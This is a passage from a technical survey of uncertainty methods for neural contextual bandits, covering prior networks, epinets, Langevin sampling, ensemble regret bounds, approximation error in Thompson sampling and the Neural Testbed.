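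The wheel bandit can produce the same agreement between ensemble members. In the inner region, actions 2 to 5 always give a reward of about 1.0. The simplest function that fits these rewards is a constant, and if every member extends it to the outer ring, none predicts more than action 1's reward of 1.2. If predictions drift towards the average target on unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues found, members with similar average targets would also make similar predictions there.

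### Random prior networks

Osband and colleagues restore the missing draw by giving each member a second network that never learns. For member $k$:

1. Draw a network $p_k$ with random weights and freeze it.
2. Give the member its own noisy or bootstrapped version of the data.
3. Train a second network $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k(x)+p_k(x)$ fits these data.
4. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

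Where there are data, $f_k$ learns to cancel $p_k$, and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces this cancellation, and the sums differ because the frozen networks $p_k$ differ. For linear models with the right noise and penalty, this method again gives exact posterior draws. In the regression test, the members now disagreed on both sides of the data.

The frozen networks can prompt useful exploration without predicting the true rewards accurately. In the wheel bandit, it is enough for a member to predict 1.3 for action 2 in the matching part of the ring, since trying the action there reveals the reward of 50. But the members' predictions must still differ in the ring after training on the inner region. If the frozen networks' outputs vary slowly with the input, a trained network that cancels one of them up to a radius of 0.95 may cancel it almost as well at 0.97, so a thin ring could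 still go unexplored.

The scale of the frozen networks therefore matters. In a test that involved swinging up and balancing a pole, an agent with small-scale frozen networks settled for doing nothing, while the influence of large-scale ones took longer to fade. The more obvious alternative, a penalty that pulls each member's weights towards their random starting values, gave little benefit. Osband and colleagues suggest that in a large network such a penalty has little effect on the output, whereas a frozen network affects it directly.

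Their main evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In one set of problems, an agent moved through a grid with up to 60 rows, and only one sequence of moves earned a positive total reward. Ensembles of 20 members, with or without priors, did much better than epsilon-greedy, but only those with frozen prior networks kept succeeding as the grids grew. These tasks reward planning over many steps, which a contextual bandit does not require, but they also test whether members keep exploring situations they have no data on. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar pattern on another set of reinforcement-learning tasks, where ensembles whose members differed only in their starting weights behaved much like a single network.

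Training an ensemble of twenty networks takes about twenty times as much computation as training one. The learner can train them in parallel to finish sooner, but the total computation stays the same.

### Epistemic neural networks

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) try to get the variety of a large ensemble from a single network. An epistemic neural network takes a second input $z$, called the epistemic index, which the learner draws at random from a fixed distribution. Each value of $z$ gives one plausible reward model, and the way the output $f(x,z)$ varies with $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble fits this definition if $z$ specifies which member to use.

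Their own design, the epinet, draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution with a handful of dimensions, or a few dozen. It has three parts:

$$f(x,z)=\underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}}+\underbrace{\sigma_L(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{small trainable network}}+\underbrace{\sigma_P(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{fixed prior network}}.$$

The base network is a conventional reward model, and $\phi(x)$ denotes features from it, such as its last hidden layer. Training treats these features as fixed inputs to the two small networks, so training the epinet does not change the base network. A designer can therefore add an epinet to a pretrained network.

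Suppose each action has two features, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and every record so far has $\phi_2=0$. Let $z$ be a single number and let the prior network output $z(\phi_1+\phi_2)$. To fit the data at every value of $z$, the trainable network must learn to output about $-z\phi_1$. For an action with $\phi_1=0$ and $\phi_2=1$, the term $z$ remains in the prediction, so a draw of $z=1.5$ raises the predicted reward by 1.5 and a draw of $-1$ lowers it by 1. The learner draws one $z$ per round and takes the action with the highest $f(x,z)$.

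The epinet can also imitate the noisy data of an ensemble. Each record $s$ gets a fixed random vector $c_s$ of length 1, and when the learner trains with index $z$, it adds $\sigma c_s^\top z$ to the reward. A single network thus learns from a different noisy dataset for every $z$. For linear models with normal noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this approaches the exact posterior as the number of dimensions of $z$ grows. They left the noise out for image classification, where labels are almost always consistent, but recommend considering it when labels are noisier, as they are with clicks.

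An epinet saves memory and computation by sharing one base network across all values of $z$, whereas an ensemble of 100 networks stores and trains 100 complete sets of weights. The base network processes each input only once, however many values of $z$ the learner tries. In the tests on a large image collection, the epinet's trainable part had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the whole model had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. This model beat the 100-member ensemble at joint prediction, which means giving a probability for several outcomes together.

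An epinet that takes only the last hidden layer as input gives the same uncertainty to any two inputs with the same features, as other last-layer methods do. Osband and colleagues reduced this limitation by also giving the epinet the raw input in small tests and by adding prior networks that act directly on the images. The prior needs the right scale here too. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* found that the epinet explored about as well as an ensemble with priors but was somewhat more sensitive to the scale of the problem.

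### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling draws from the posterior by adding noise to gradient descent. Let $U(\theta)$ be the negative logarithm of the posterior density, which for a network with normal reward noise is the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, suitably scaled. Each step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla U(\theta)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

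where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient pulls the weights towards values that fit the data, and the noise $\xi$ keeps them from settling. With small steps and enough of them, the weights visit each region about as often as the posterior says they should. The learner stops after some number of steps and acts on the current weights. It needs only one network and no assumption that the weights are independent, and it can save computation by calculating the gradient on a random batch of records.

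It is hard to know how many Langevin steps are enough. In the earlier linear example, the learner had 99 observations along one feature and three along the other, and the exact posterior gave the two actions rewards of 0.6 ± 0.1 and 0.4 ± 0.5. Thompson sampling took the second action in about 35% of draws. If the learner starts from weights of zero and takes 50 Langevin steps with $\eta=0.001$, the first weight converges, but the second moves only 18% of the way to its posterior mean, and its standard deviation is 0.29 instead of 0.5. The learner then takes the second action in only about 4% of draws, compared with 34% after 1,000 steps.

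Stopping early thus removes exploration where data are scarce, because the gradient is weak there. More data on the first action make this worse, because the step size has to stay below a limit that falls as the loss becomes steeper. With 9,999 observations along the first feature, the learner would need about 100,000 steps to reach the same accuracy. Starting from the previous round's weights instead of zero shortens training, but it makes successive draws similar, so the learner may repeat a mistake for many rounds.

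The sampled weights of a neural network may also stay near one good solution and never reach others that fit equally well. Osband and colleagues note that this kind of sampling can recover the exact posterior in the limit, but say it takes too much computation to be practical for large models.

### Regret bounds for ensembles

Practitioners widely adopted ensembles well before anyone could prove much about them. Proofs are difficult because each member keeps its noise from round to round. Ordinary Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw every round, independent of the past. In an ensemble, the noise added in earlier rounds influences which actions the learner takes, and so which records receive noise later. Redrawing all the noise every round would remove this dependence, but the total number of draws would grow with the square of the number of rounds.

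The first regret bound for an ensemble of neural networks comes from Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. All members start from the same weights and differ only in the normal noise added to their rewards. With $K$ actions and an ensemble of order $K\log T$ members, regret is of order

$$\tilde d^{\,3/2}\sqrt T$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension. This is $\sqrt{\tilde d}$ times the bound for NeuralUCB, and Sun and colleagues attribute the extra factor to the stored noise.

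The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests, because it assumes the same $K$ feature vectors in every round. This excludes a site whose visitors change. Under this assumption, $\tilde d$ stays bounded as the number of rounds grows, so Deb and colleagues' objection to the NeuralUCB bound does not apply. But if the actions have little in common, $\tilde d$ can be close to $K$, and the bound is then far worse than the $\sqrt{KT}$ that UCB1 achieves by treating each action separately.

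The required width is even larger than in earlier work. For a fixed penalty on the weights, it grows at least as fast as $T^{13}$, so 100 rounds would require layers of at least $10^{26}$ units, ignoring constants. In experiments with 50 actions and 10,000 rounds, Sun and colleagues used 20 units per layer and ten ensemble members, far fewer than $K\log T$, which is about 460. Regret was similar to or lower than that of the other neural methods, and choosing an action took much less computation than with NeuralUCB.

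For linear models, theory has come closer to practice. An early analysis needed on the order of $dT$ members, more than one for every round. By early 2026, Janz and colleagues had reduced this to $d\log T$, with regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the same rate as linear Thompson sampling. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, lowered the number again, to the order of

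$$d\log d+d\log\log T,$$

without increasing the regret. For 20 features and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the three expressions give 20 million, 276 and 112 members.

The algorithm redraws each ensemble member's accumulated noise whenever the data matrix $A_t$ has more than doubled in some direction since the last redraw. Each such increase at least doubles the determinant of $A_t$. The determinant's growth is bounded, so with 20 features, a million rounds and the smallest penalty that the theorem allows, there can be at most about 190 redraws. Between redraws the matrix changes little, which makes the stored noise much easier to analyse. With $K$ actions, the algorithm has regret of order $d\sqrt{T\log K}$, a rate that earlier ensemble analyses had not reached.

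An ensemble cannot be much smaller than the number of features, $d$, at least in the worst case. Janz and colleagues showed that with $d/2$ members or fewer, regret can be linear. Intuitively, a few noise vectors cannot cover many directions, so there may be a good action for which no member ever gives an optimistic reward estimate.

The hidden constants are large, however. One of Sun and colleagues' lemmas, for models such as logistic regression, requires $2000\,d\log(T/\delta)$ members, or about 670,000 for 20 features, a million rounds and 95% confidence. They used ten in their experiments. These results are therefore more useful for understanding how the number of members should grow with the size of the problem than for choosing how many to train. It is also unclear what should replace $d$ for a neural network. Using the number of weights would make the ensemble impossibly large, and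 the effective dimension depends on the contexts.

### Filling in missing outcomes

All of these methods express uncertainty through weights or functions, whereas Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, express it through the outcomes that the learner has not seen. If a news site knew how every visitor would respond to every article, past and future, it could fit the best policy to the complete table of responses. The site is uncertain about the best action because it doesn't know the missing entries in that table.

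Their algorithm relies on a sequence model, a network that predicts the next outcome of an action from its earlier outcomes, the visitors' features and information such as the article's headline. They train it in advance on many earlier tasks, for example the articles of previous days. In each round the learner then

1. generates a value for every missing outcome of every action, one after another, with each generated value becoming part of the input for the next;
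2. fits a policy to the completed table;
3. takes the action that this policy recommends for the current visitor.

If the sequence model were perfect, this would be exact Thompson sampling. During the task, the model learns from the growing record in its input, so its weights do not change.

The two coins from the start illustrate why the learner generates a long sequence rather than a single outcome. One coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and the other is new. If a correct model generates 500 more tosses of the familiar coin, about half are heads every time. For the new coin, each head makes the next more likely, so every total from 0 to 500 heads is equally likely. The reward noise averages out over a long sequence, so the remaining variation between totals reflects epistemic uncertainty.

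A learner that compared single sampled outcomes would confuse randomness in the rewards with uncertainty about their means. Osband and colleagues' 2018 paper has an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and the other always gives slightly less than 1. If the second action's reward is 0.9, a learner that samples one outcome for each action and chooses the higher picks the first action half the time. It averages 0.2 less reward per round than it would by always choosing the second, even though it knows both reward distributions exactly.

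Zhang and colleagues bound the average regret per round by

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\,H}{2T}}+\sqrt{2\,\bigl(\ell(p_\theta)-\ell(p^*)\bigr)}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the best policy's choices, given the contexts and whatever the learner knows at the start. With ten articles and 500 visitors, the first term is 0.15 if each article is equally likely to be the best one for everybody. If the headlines narrow the choice to two articles, it falls to 0.08. Earlier bounds did not express this benefit of prior information.

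The second term accounts for error in the sequence model, whose prediction loss is $\ell(p_\theta)$ compared with $\ell(p^*)$ for the true distribution. It does not shrink as the run gets longer. The loss $\ell$ is summed over all actions and rounds, which is 5,000 predictions in this example. To keep the term below 0.1, the model's excess loss must average less than one millionth of a nat (the unit of loss under the natural logarithm) per prediction. No one could verify such accuracy with realistic amounts of data, so the bound is more useful as a reason to train better sequence models than as a guarantee.

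In experiments with ten actions and 500 rounds, the method had clearly lower regret than linear Thompson sampling and LinUCB, both on simulated data and on a news task built from real headlines. This mostly shows the value of training on earlier tasks, which the linear methods lacked. But the method also beat greedy choice, epsilon-greedy and softmax when they used the same sequence model, so generating whole sequences did improve exploration in this setting.

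The setting is favourable in some respects. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner knows how contexts are distributed and that outcomes are independent across actions. Their main algorithm also trains on earlier tasks with the outcomes of all actions, whereas a real log records outcomes only for the actions taken. They do describe a bootstrap method for incomplete logs. Each decision also requires a lot of computation. Early in a run, the learner generates nearly 5,000 outcomes and fits a policy for each decision, whereas a greedy learner makes ten predictions.

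### Resampling the input of a pretrained model

*Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* applies the bootstrap to a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables. Given labelled examples from a new table as input, the network predicts the label of another row without further training. In each round, the learner samples its history with replacement, drawing as many records as the history contains, and gives them to the frozen model as examples. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

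Each record is absent from about 37% of these resamples. If an action has been tried once and failed, the model therefore has no data on it in about 37% of rounds and predicts its reward as if it were untried. After four failures, this happens in about 2% of rounds. Bootstrapped networks without priors also lose records, but their predictions for an untried action depend on little more than their random starting weights. Here the pretraining acts as the prior, although the pretrained model's predictions are not guaranteed to be high enough to make the learner try the action again.

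The experiments used classification datasets converted into bandit problems of up to 10,000 rounds. The table shows regret for three ways of choosing actions with the same pretrained model, TabPFN. "Sampling" means picking each action with probability proportional to its predicted chance of success.

| Dataset | Greedy | Sampling | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 2,887 | 2,761 | 2,752 |
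| Isolet | 3,777 | 3,589 | 3,575 |
| Letter | 4,481 | 4,342 | 4,074 |
| MNIST | 1,793 | 1,654 | 1,453 |
| Mushroom | 36 | 40 | 39 |
| Shuttle | 88 | 94 | 106 |

The bootstrap reduced regret by 5% to 19% compared with greedy choice on the four harder datasets, and increased it on the two easy ones. Its advantage over sampling was less than 1% on Covertype and Isolet, much smaller than the variation between runs. The paper's statement that sampling did significantly worse could therefore be true only for Letter and MNIST.

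The pretrained model often mattered more than the exploration rule. On Isolet, Mushroom and Shuttle, even TabPFN with greedy action selection had lower regret than NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling and a bootstrapped ensemble, which all trained their networks from scratch. But on MNIST, the bootstrapped ensemble's regret of 1,473 was well below greedy TabPFN's and about equal to the full method's.

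TabPFN makes decisions slowly because it processes the whole history again in every round. On Isolet, it took about four seconds per round, roughly seven times as long as the neural methods. Limiting the input to 2,000 records cut this to under 1.5 seconds, and choosing the records most similar to the current context kept regret about the same. That delay may be acceptable for a decision made a few times an hour, but a busy news page has to choose an article in a fraction of a second.

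## How accurate an uncertainty estimate must be

Dropout, ensembles, gradient-based confidence widths and last-layer regression replace a network's exact posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute. Researchers who use these approximations to guide exploration hope that a rough one is good enough, since Thompson sampling only has to try actions that might be best. Results for simple bandits suggest that the kind of error matters as much as its size, and that it also matters whether the error shrinks as data accumulate.

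### Too little and too much exploration

In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) studied a learner that draws from an approximation $Q$ instead of the exact posterior $\Pi$. They measured the error with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is large if $Q$ gives substantial probability to reward models that are almost impossible under $\Pi$. $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ is large if $Q$ gives almost no probability to models that are plausible under $\Pi$.

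One of their constructions produces too little exploration. Suppose arm 1 is better by 0.1, but the learner's prior gives a probability of 90% to arm 2 being better. Suppose also that, under the prior, the difference between the arms is independent of arm 2's mean reward, so trials of arm 2 provide no information about which arm is better. Exact Thompson sampling would begin by taking arm 1 in 10% of rounds and would learn from the results. The approximation deletes every model in which arm 1 is better and scales up the rest:

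$$q(m)=\begin{cases}\pi(m)/0.9 & \text{if } m_2>m_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the arms' mean rewards and $\pi$ and $q$ are the densities of $\Pi$ and $Q$. The error $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105 nats. The learner now takes arm 2 in every round. Its data never change the 90%, so the error stays at 0.105 and the regret grows by 0.1 per round forever. If the prior had favoured arm 2 with 99%, an error of only 0.01 would have had the same effect.

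Shifting a small amount of probability can cause too much exploration. Phan and colleagues divide the density of all models in which arm 1 is better by a constant slightly above 1, such as 1.05, and move the freed probability to models in which arm 2 is better. The resulting approximation $Q$ has $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ of at most $\ln 1.05$, or 0.049 nats. If the same shift occurs in every round, the learner takes arm 2, the worse arm, at least 4.8% of the time, however much data it has. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.095 would take it about as often.

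A bound on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, which variational inference minimises, allows permanent under-exploration, while a bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$, which expectation propagation aims to minimise, allows permanent over-exploration.

### When forced exploration helps

Phan and colleagues proved that a learner that under-explores can achieve sublinear regret if it also picks an arm uniformly at random with a probability such as $1/t$ in round $t$. This probability falls to zero slowly enough that the learner still tries every arm infinitely often. The exact posterior $\Pi$ then concentrates on the best arm, and so does the approximation $Q$ if $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ stays bounded, even by a large constant.

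However, the approximation may be slow to follow the exact posterior. With an error of 0.105 nats, a learner can still take arm 2 in 3.9% of rounds when the exact posterior gives that arm a one-in-a-thousand chance of being best, and in 1.2% of rounds when the chance is one in a million. The theorem gives no rate, and picking at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ produces only about 14 random picks in a million rounds, so a company might wait a long time to benefit.

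Random picks do not fix over-exploration, because the learner already has the data it needs but its draws don't reflect that data. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a two-arm problem with a misleading prior. They multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 or by 0.3, and both changes raised regret over 100 rounds. Adding random picks lowered regret for the narrow posterior but not for the wide one. Random picks also helped mean-field variational inference and a five-member ensemble on a problem with 50 arms.

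These theorems concern the worst case. A particular approximation with a constant error may still give low regret, but a small error alone does not guarantee it.

### Errors that shrink with data

An approximation error can reduce reward even if it shrinks with data. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which arm 1 has a mean reward of 1 and arm 2 has a mean of 0. After $n$ trials of arm 2, the approximation moves a fraction $n^{-\alpha}$ of that arm's posterior to a reward of 2. A draw of 2 almost always exceeds the draw for arm 1, so the learner takes arm 2 with a probability of about $n^{-\alpha}$ or more. Since $n$ cannot exceed the number of rounds, regret is at least of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ for $\alpha$ below 1. For $\alpha=1/2$ and a million rounds, this argument gives a regret of about 2,000.

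The actual regret in this example is higher because the error shrinks only when the learner takes arm 2, the bad arm. If the learner takes it with probability $n^{-\alpha}$, then $n$ grows like $T^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, which gives about 13,000 bad choices in the same million rounds. Logarithmic regret would require the misplaced probability to fall exponentially with $n$, as the tail of the exact posterior does.

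Mazumdar and colleagues also showed that a suitable sampler can be accurate enough. Their Langevin algorithm keeps regret logarithmic with a constant number of steps per round, if each round starts from the previous round's sample. The proof limits both how often draws stray from the true parameters and how far. But it assumes that each arm has its own parameters and that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in them. The posterior therefore has a single peak, whereas a neural network's posterior can have many.

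### Bounding the error in both directions

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, give a more optimistic answer. They assume that both $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ stay below a constant for every arm. As data accumulate, the exact posteriors of a good and a bad arm move apart, until the two arms can be told apart under any approximation within these limits. Regret is then of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, even though the error never shrinks. They also construct cases where only $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ is bounded and both Thompson sampling and their own algorithm have linear regret.

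The algorithm chooses the arm with the highest upper quantile of its approximate posterior. The usual Bayesian version uses a quantile of about $1-1/t$, whereas Huang and colleagues use about $1-1/\sqrt t$. In round 10,000, this means the 99th percentile instead of the 99.99th. The less extreme quantile is safer because a small error in the posterior can shift its extreme quantiles a lot.

The proof covers arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and no contexts. The logarithmic factor is at least $(\ln T)^5$, or about 500,000 for a million rounds, so the bound is far above the largest possible regret over that many rounds. The result still identifies a useful condition, which is that an approximation must keep any action that might be best and drop actions that the data have ruled out.

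### Leaving out correlations

Many approximations for neural networks, such as NeuralUCB's diagonal shortcut, ignore correlations between weights. This can produce too much or too little exploration, depending on how the approximation leaves the correlations out.

Take a Gaussian posterior over two weights, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.26&-4.74\\-4.74&5.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

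Such a posterior arises when the data determine the difference between the weights well but their sum poorly. One shortcut keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which gives each weight a variance of 1. Another keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives each weight a variance of $1/5.26=0.19$.

The table shows the variance of the predicted reward for an action with features $(0.71, 0.71)$, which depends on the sum of the weights, and for one with features $(0.71,-0.71)$, which depends on their difference. It also shows how often Thompson sampling would choose each action over a rival whose known reward is 1 higher than the action's predicted reward.

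| Posterior | Variance, sum | Variance, difference | Chosen, sum | Chosen, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.9 | 0.1 | 23% | 0.08% |
| Covariance diagonal | 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Precision diagonal | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With the covariance diagonal, the learner keeps trying an action that the data have almost ruled out, while with the precision diagonal it neglects an action whose reward is still very uncertain. Phan and colleagues' theorems cover these two errors. Among diagonal approximations, the covariance diagonal minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ and the precision diagonal minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, as in mean-field variational inference. Each has a divergence of 0.83 nats in the direction it minimises and 3.43 nats in the other.

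Riquelme and colleagues compared the two shortcuts in a simulated linear bandit with 20 arms, where they could also compute the exact posterior. The precision diagonal had lower regret than the exact posterior. The covariance diagonal did badly when they increased the number of features from 15 to 30. They attributed its poor performance to exploring too much in many dimensions at once and repeatedly acting on implausible models.

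The two-weight example shows how implausible the sampled models become. The squared distance of a draw from the mean, measured in posterior standard deviations, averages 2 under the exact posterior and 10.5 when sampling uses only the covariance diagonal. With 15 such pairs of weights, the averages are 30 and 158, and draws from the exact posterior practically never reach 158.

Riquelme and colleagues also ran linear Thompson sampling on real datasets. The table gives the regret of untuned versions as a percentage of the regret from choosing uniformly at random.

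| Dataset | Exact posterior | Precision diagonal | Covariance diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6.1 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| Statlog | 7.6 | 7.5 | 51.3 |
| Covertype | 34.4 | 34.4 | 95.5 |
| Financial | 7.3 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Jester | 59.1 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

The precision diagonal matched or beat the exact posterior on all but one dataset, while the covariance diagonal was hardly better than random choice on Covertype. Settings tuned on Statlog reduced the covariance diagonal's regret on Covertype to 42.7, so part of its poor performance came from a prior that was too wide. These results favour the view that a rough uncertainty estimate can be good enough, at least if it errs by being too narrow. They do not contradict the theorems, because under-exploration adds little regret when the learner happens to settle on good actions.

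### How a wrong posterior collects misleading data

In a bandit problem, the learner uses an approximate posterior to choose its next action, which determines what data it collects next. Riquelme and colleagues point out that this makes the distance between the approximate and exact posteriors a poor guide to performance. Suppose a learner gets stuck on one bad action. After thousands of trials, both posteriors describe that action accurately and remain near the prior for all the others. The two posteriors are therefore close, even though the learner's regret is very large.

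An approximate posterior should be compared with the posterior the learner would have had if it had used exact Thompson sampling from the start. Riquelme and colleagues illustrated this with six arms, 20 features and 500 rounds. Two independent runs of exact Thompson sampling ended with similar posteriors, except for arms that were best in only a few contexts. A run that used a diagonal approximation to the covariance ended with a posterior much further from these two. When they fitted the same approximation to data from an exact run, much of the disagreement disappeared. The rest came from the correlations that the diagonal approximation leaves out.

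Phan and colleagues separated the choice of actions from the collection of data to measure how each affected regret. When exact Thompson sampling collected the data, the regret of the under-exploring approximations fell significantly. When an approximation collected the data and the exact posterior chose the actions, regret was about as high as with the approximation alone, so most of the harm came from the data. But for the posterior that was too wide, the data were as good as those from exact sampling, and its draws caused the regret.

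### Why calibrated single predictions are not enough

Nobody can compute the exact posterior, but a learner can still test the predictions its approximation makes. The usual test is calibration, which requires, for example, that events with a predicted probability of 50% happen about half the time. This test does not measure whether the model separates epistemic uncertainty from reward noise.

Compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands the same way, when the learner does not know which way. The right prediction for one toss is 0.5 for both. For two tosses, the probability of two heads is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other. If $p$ is the unknown chance of heads,

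$$P(\text{two heads})=(\mathbb E[p])^2+\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of $p$, which appears only in the joint prediction. For two different articles, the covariance between their click-through rates replaces this variance, so joint predictions also depend on the correlations that diagonal approximations leave out.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) turns the coins into a bandit problem. On each trial, all but one of the $K$ actions give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The last action always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0. A learner should try the last action early, since one trial settles its value, but a learner that uses only single predictions cannot tell this action from the others. With 100 actions, a learner that chooses at random until it finds the last one has an expected regret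 of about 25, compared with 0.5 for exact Thompson sampling.

Wen and colleagues also proved that accurate joint predictions are sufficient for a variant of Thompson sampling. Suppose that in every round the learner can predict $\tau$ future outcomes of all $K$ actions jointly, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ in $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$, where the two distributions are now over outcomes. Then

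$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\ln K}+\Bigl(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\Bigr)T.$$

For ten actions and a million rounds, the first term is about 3,400. To keep each of the other two terms below 0.01 per round, the learner would have to predict 500,000 outcomes of every action with a total error of at most 0.00005 nats. No neural network is likely to be nearly that accurate, so although the theorem explains why joint predictions matter, it does not give a practical standard of accuracy.

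Some researchers doubt that joint scores are useful in practice. Wen and colleagues quote Wang, Sun and Grosse, who found in 2021 that joint likelihoods add little to marginal ones and proposed measuring predicted correlations directly. The two positions may be compatible, because when the test inputs are nearly unrelated, the covariances are close to zero and a joint score is nearly the sum of the marginal scores.

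### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) compared methods on both kinds of prediction in *The Neural Testbed*. They generated classification problems with random neural networks that had two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples, then used it to predict either one label or ten labels jointly. The loss is the divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones.

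| Method | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior networks | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

After tuning, the methods were nearly tied on single labels, with similar accuracy and calibration, but they differed clearly when predicting ten labels jointly. A single network treats the labels as independent, so its joint loss is roughly ten times its marginal loss. The plain ensemble, dropout and mean-field inference did about as well as the single network, which suggests that they captured almost none of the uncertainty that the labels share. Prior networks helped most when training data were scarce. Osband and colleagues reported that an epinet also made better joint predictions.

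To test how the quality of uncertainty estimates affects decisions, Osband and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on bandits with 1,000 fixed actions, whose rewards again came from random networks. The learners differed only in their approximate posteriors. Langevin sampling was left out because it took several orders of magnitude too much computation. Regret after 50,000 rounds correlated strongly with the joint scores but not significantly with the marginal ones. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated the comparison with an epinet included and found that bandit performance had a correlation of 0.73 with joint quality and −0.01 with marginal quality.

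Marginal accuracy may still be important despite the second figure, because tuning had made the marginal scores almost equal, leaving too little variation to explain much. The 0.73 correlation comes from repeated runs of only six methods, three with prior networks and three without, so it may largely reflect whether a method used them.

Osband and colleagues found similar rankings on joint prediction when they changed the width or the type of unit in the networks that generated the data. But the bandits had no changing contexts, and the learner's network suited the problem by design. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the Testbed as a sanity check with small-scale, artificial tasks, and Osband and colleagues present it in much the same way. Poor results in such a simple setting are a warning, but a method that does well there may still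 fail elsewhere.

### What "principled" can mean

When the posterior is exact, Thompson sampling is principled in a strong sense because the regret theorems apply. For neural networks, "principled" often refers only to a method's derivation, which is a weak reason to choose it. Dropout has a Bayesian derivation but still has linear regret in a two-arm problem, and mean-field inference had the worst joint score on the Testbed. An ensemble with prior networks did much better, although its justification for neural networks is looser.

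An approximate uncertainty estimate would be accurate enough if, despite its errors, the method kept some chance of choosing every action that could plausibly be best and gave up bad actions as evidence accumulated. Researchers can check this when an exact posterior is available for comparison. For large networks, they can only look for indirect signs of failure, for example by scoring joint predictions on similar inputs.

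Researchers could test how accurate a learner's uncertainty estimate must be by starting with a posterior they can compute, in a linear model or a very small network, and distorting it by controlled amounts. They would widen it, narrow it or remove correlations, while keeping the mean predictions the same for any given data. Comparing dropout, ensembles and other methods cannot isolate the effect of inaccurate uncertainty estimates, because the methods also differ in their predictions. Researchers would test each distorted posterior both on data collected by using it and on data collected by sampling from the exact posterior, in problems with varied contexts and problems with rare rewards, such as the wheel bandit.

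The baselines would be greedy choice and tuned gap weighting, both using the same mean predictions. If a method that uses uncertainty estimates still had lower regret than both baselines when those estimates were heavily distorted, a rough estimate would be good enough for that kind of problem. If the advantage disappeared at errors smaller than those of current neural methods, the effort of estimating uncertainty would be hard to justify for that kind of problem.

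## What benchmark comparisons show

Regret bounds poorly predict how networks of ordinary size perform, so researchers also compare different learners on the same test problems. The results of three large comparisons published between 2018 and 2025 differ on whether exploring where a model is uncertain works better than simpler rules.

### Turning a dataset into a bandit problem

Most benchmarks use classification datasets, in which the correct class of every example is known. A website's log, by contrast, records the reward of only one action per visit, so it does not show what another learner would have received. The researcher shuffles the examples and hides the labels. In each round, the learner sees the features of one example, picks a class as its action, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. On the Covertype dataset, it uses 54 features, such as elevation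 and soil, to predict which of seven types of forest covers a patch of land. A reward of 0 rules out only the type it picked. Because the researcher has the labels, they can calculate regret exactly.

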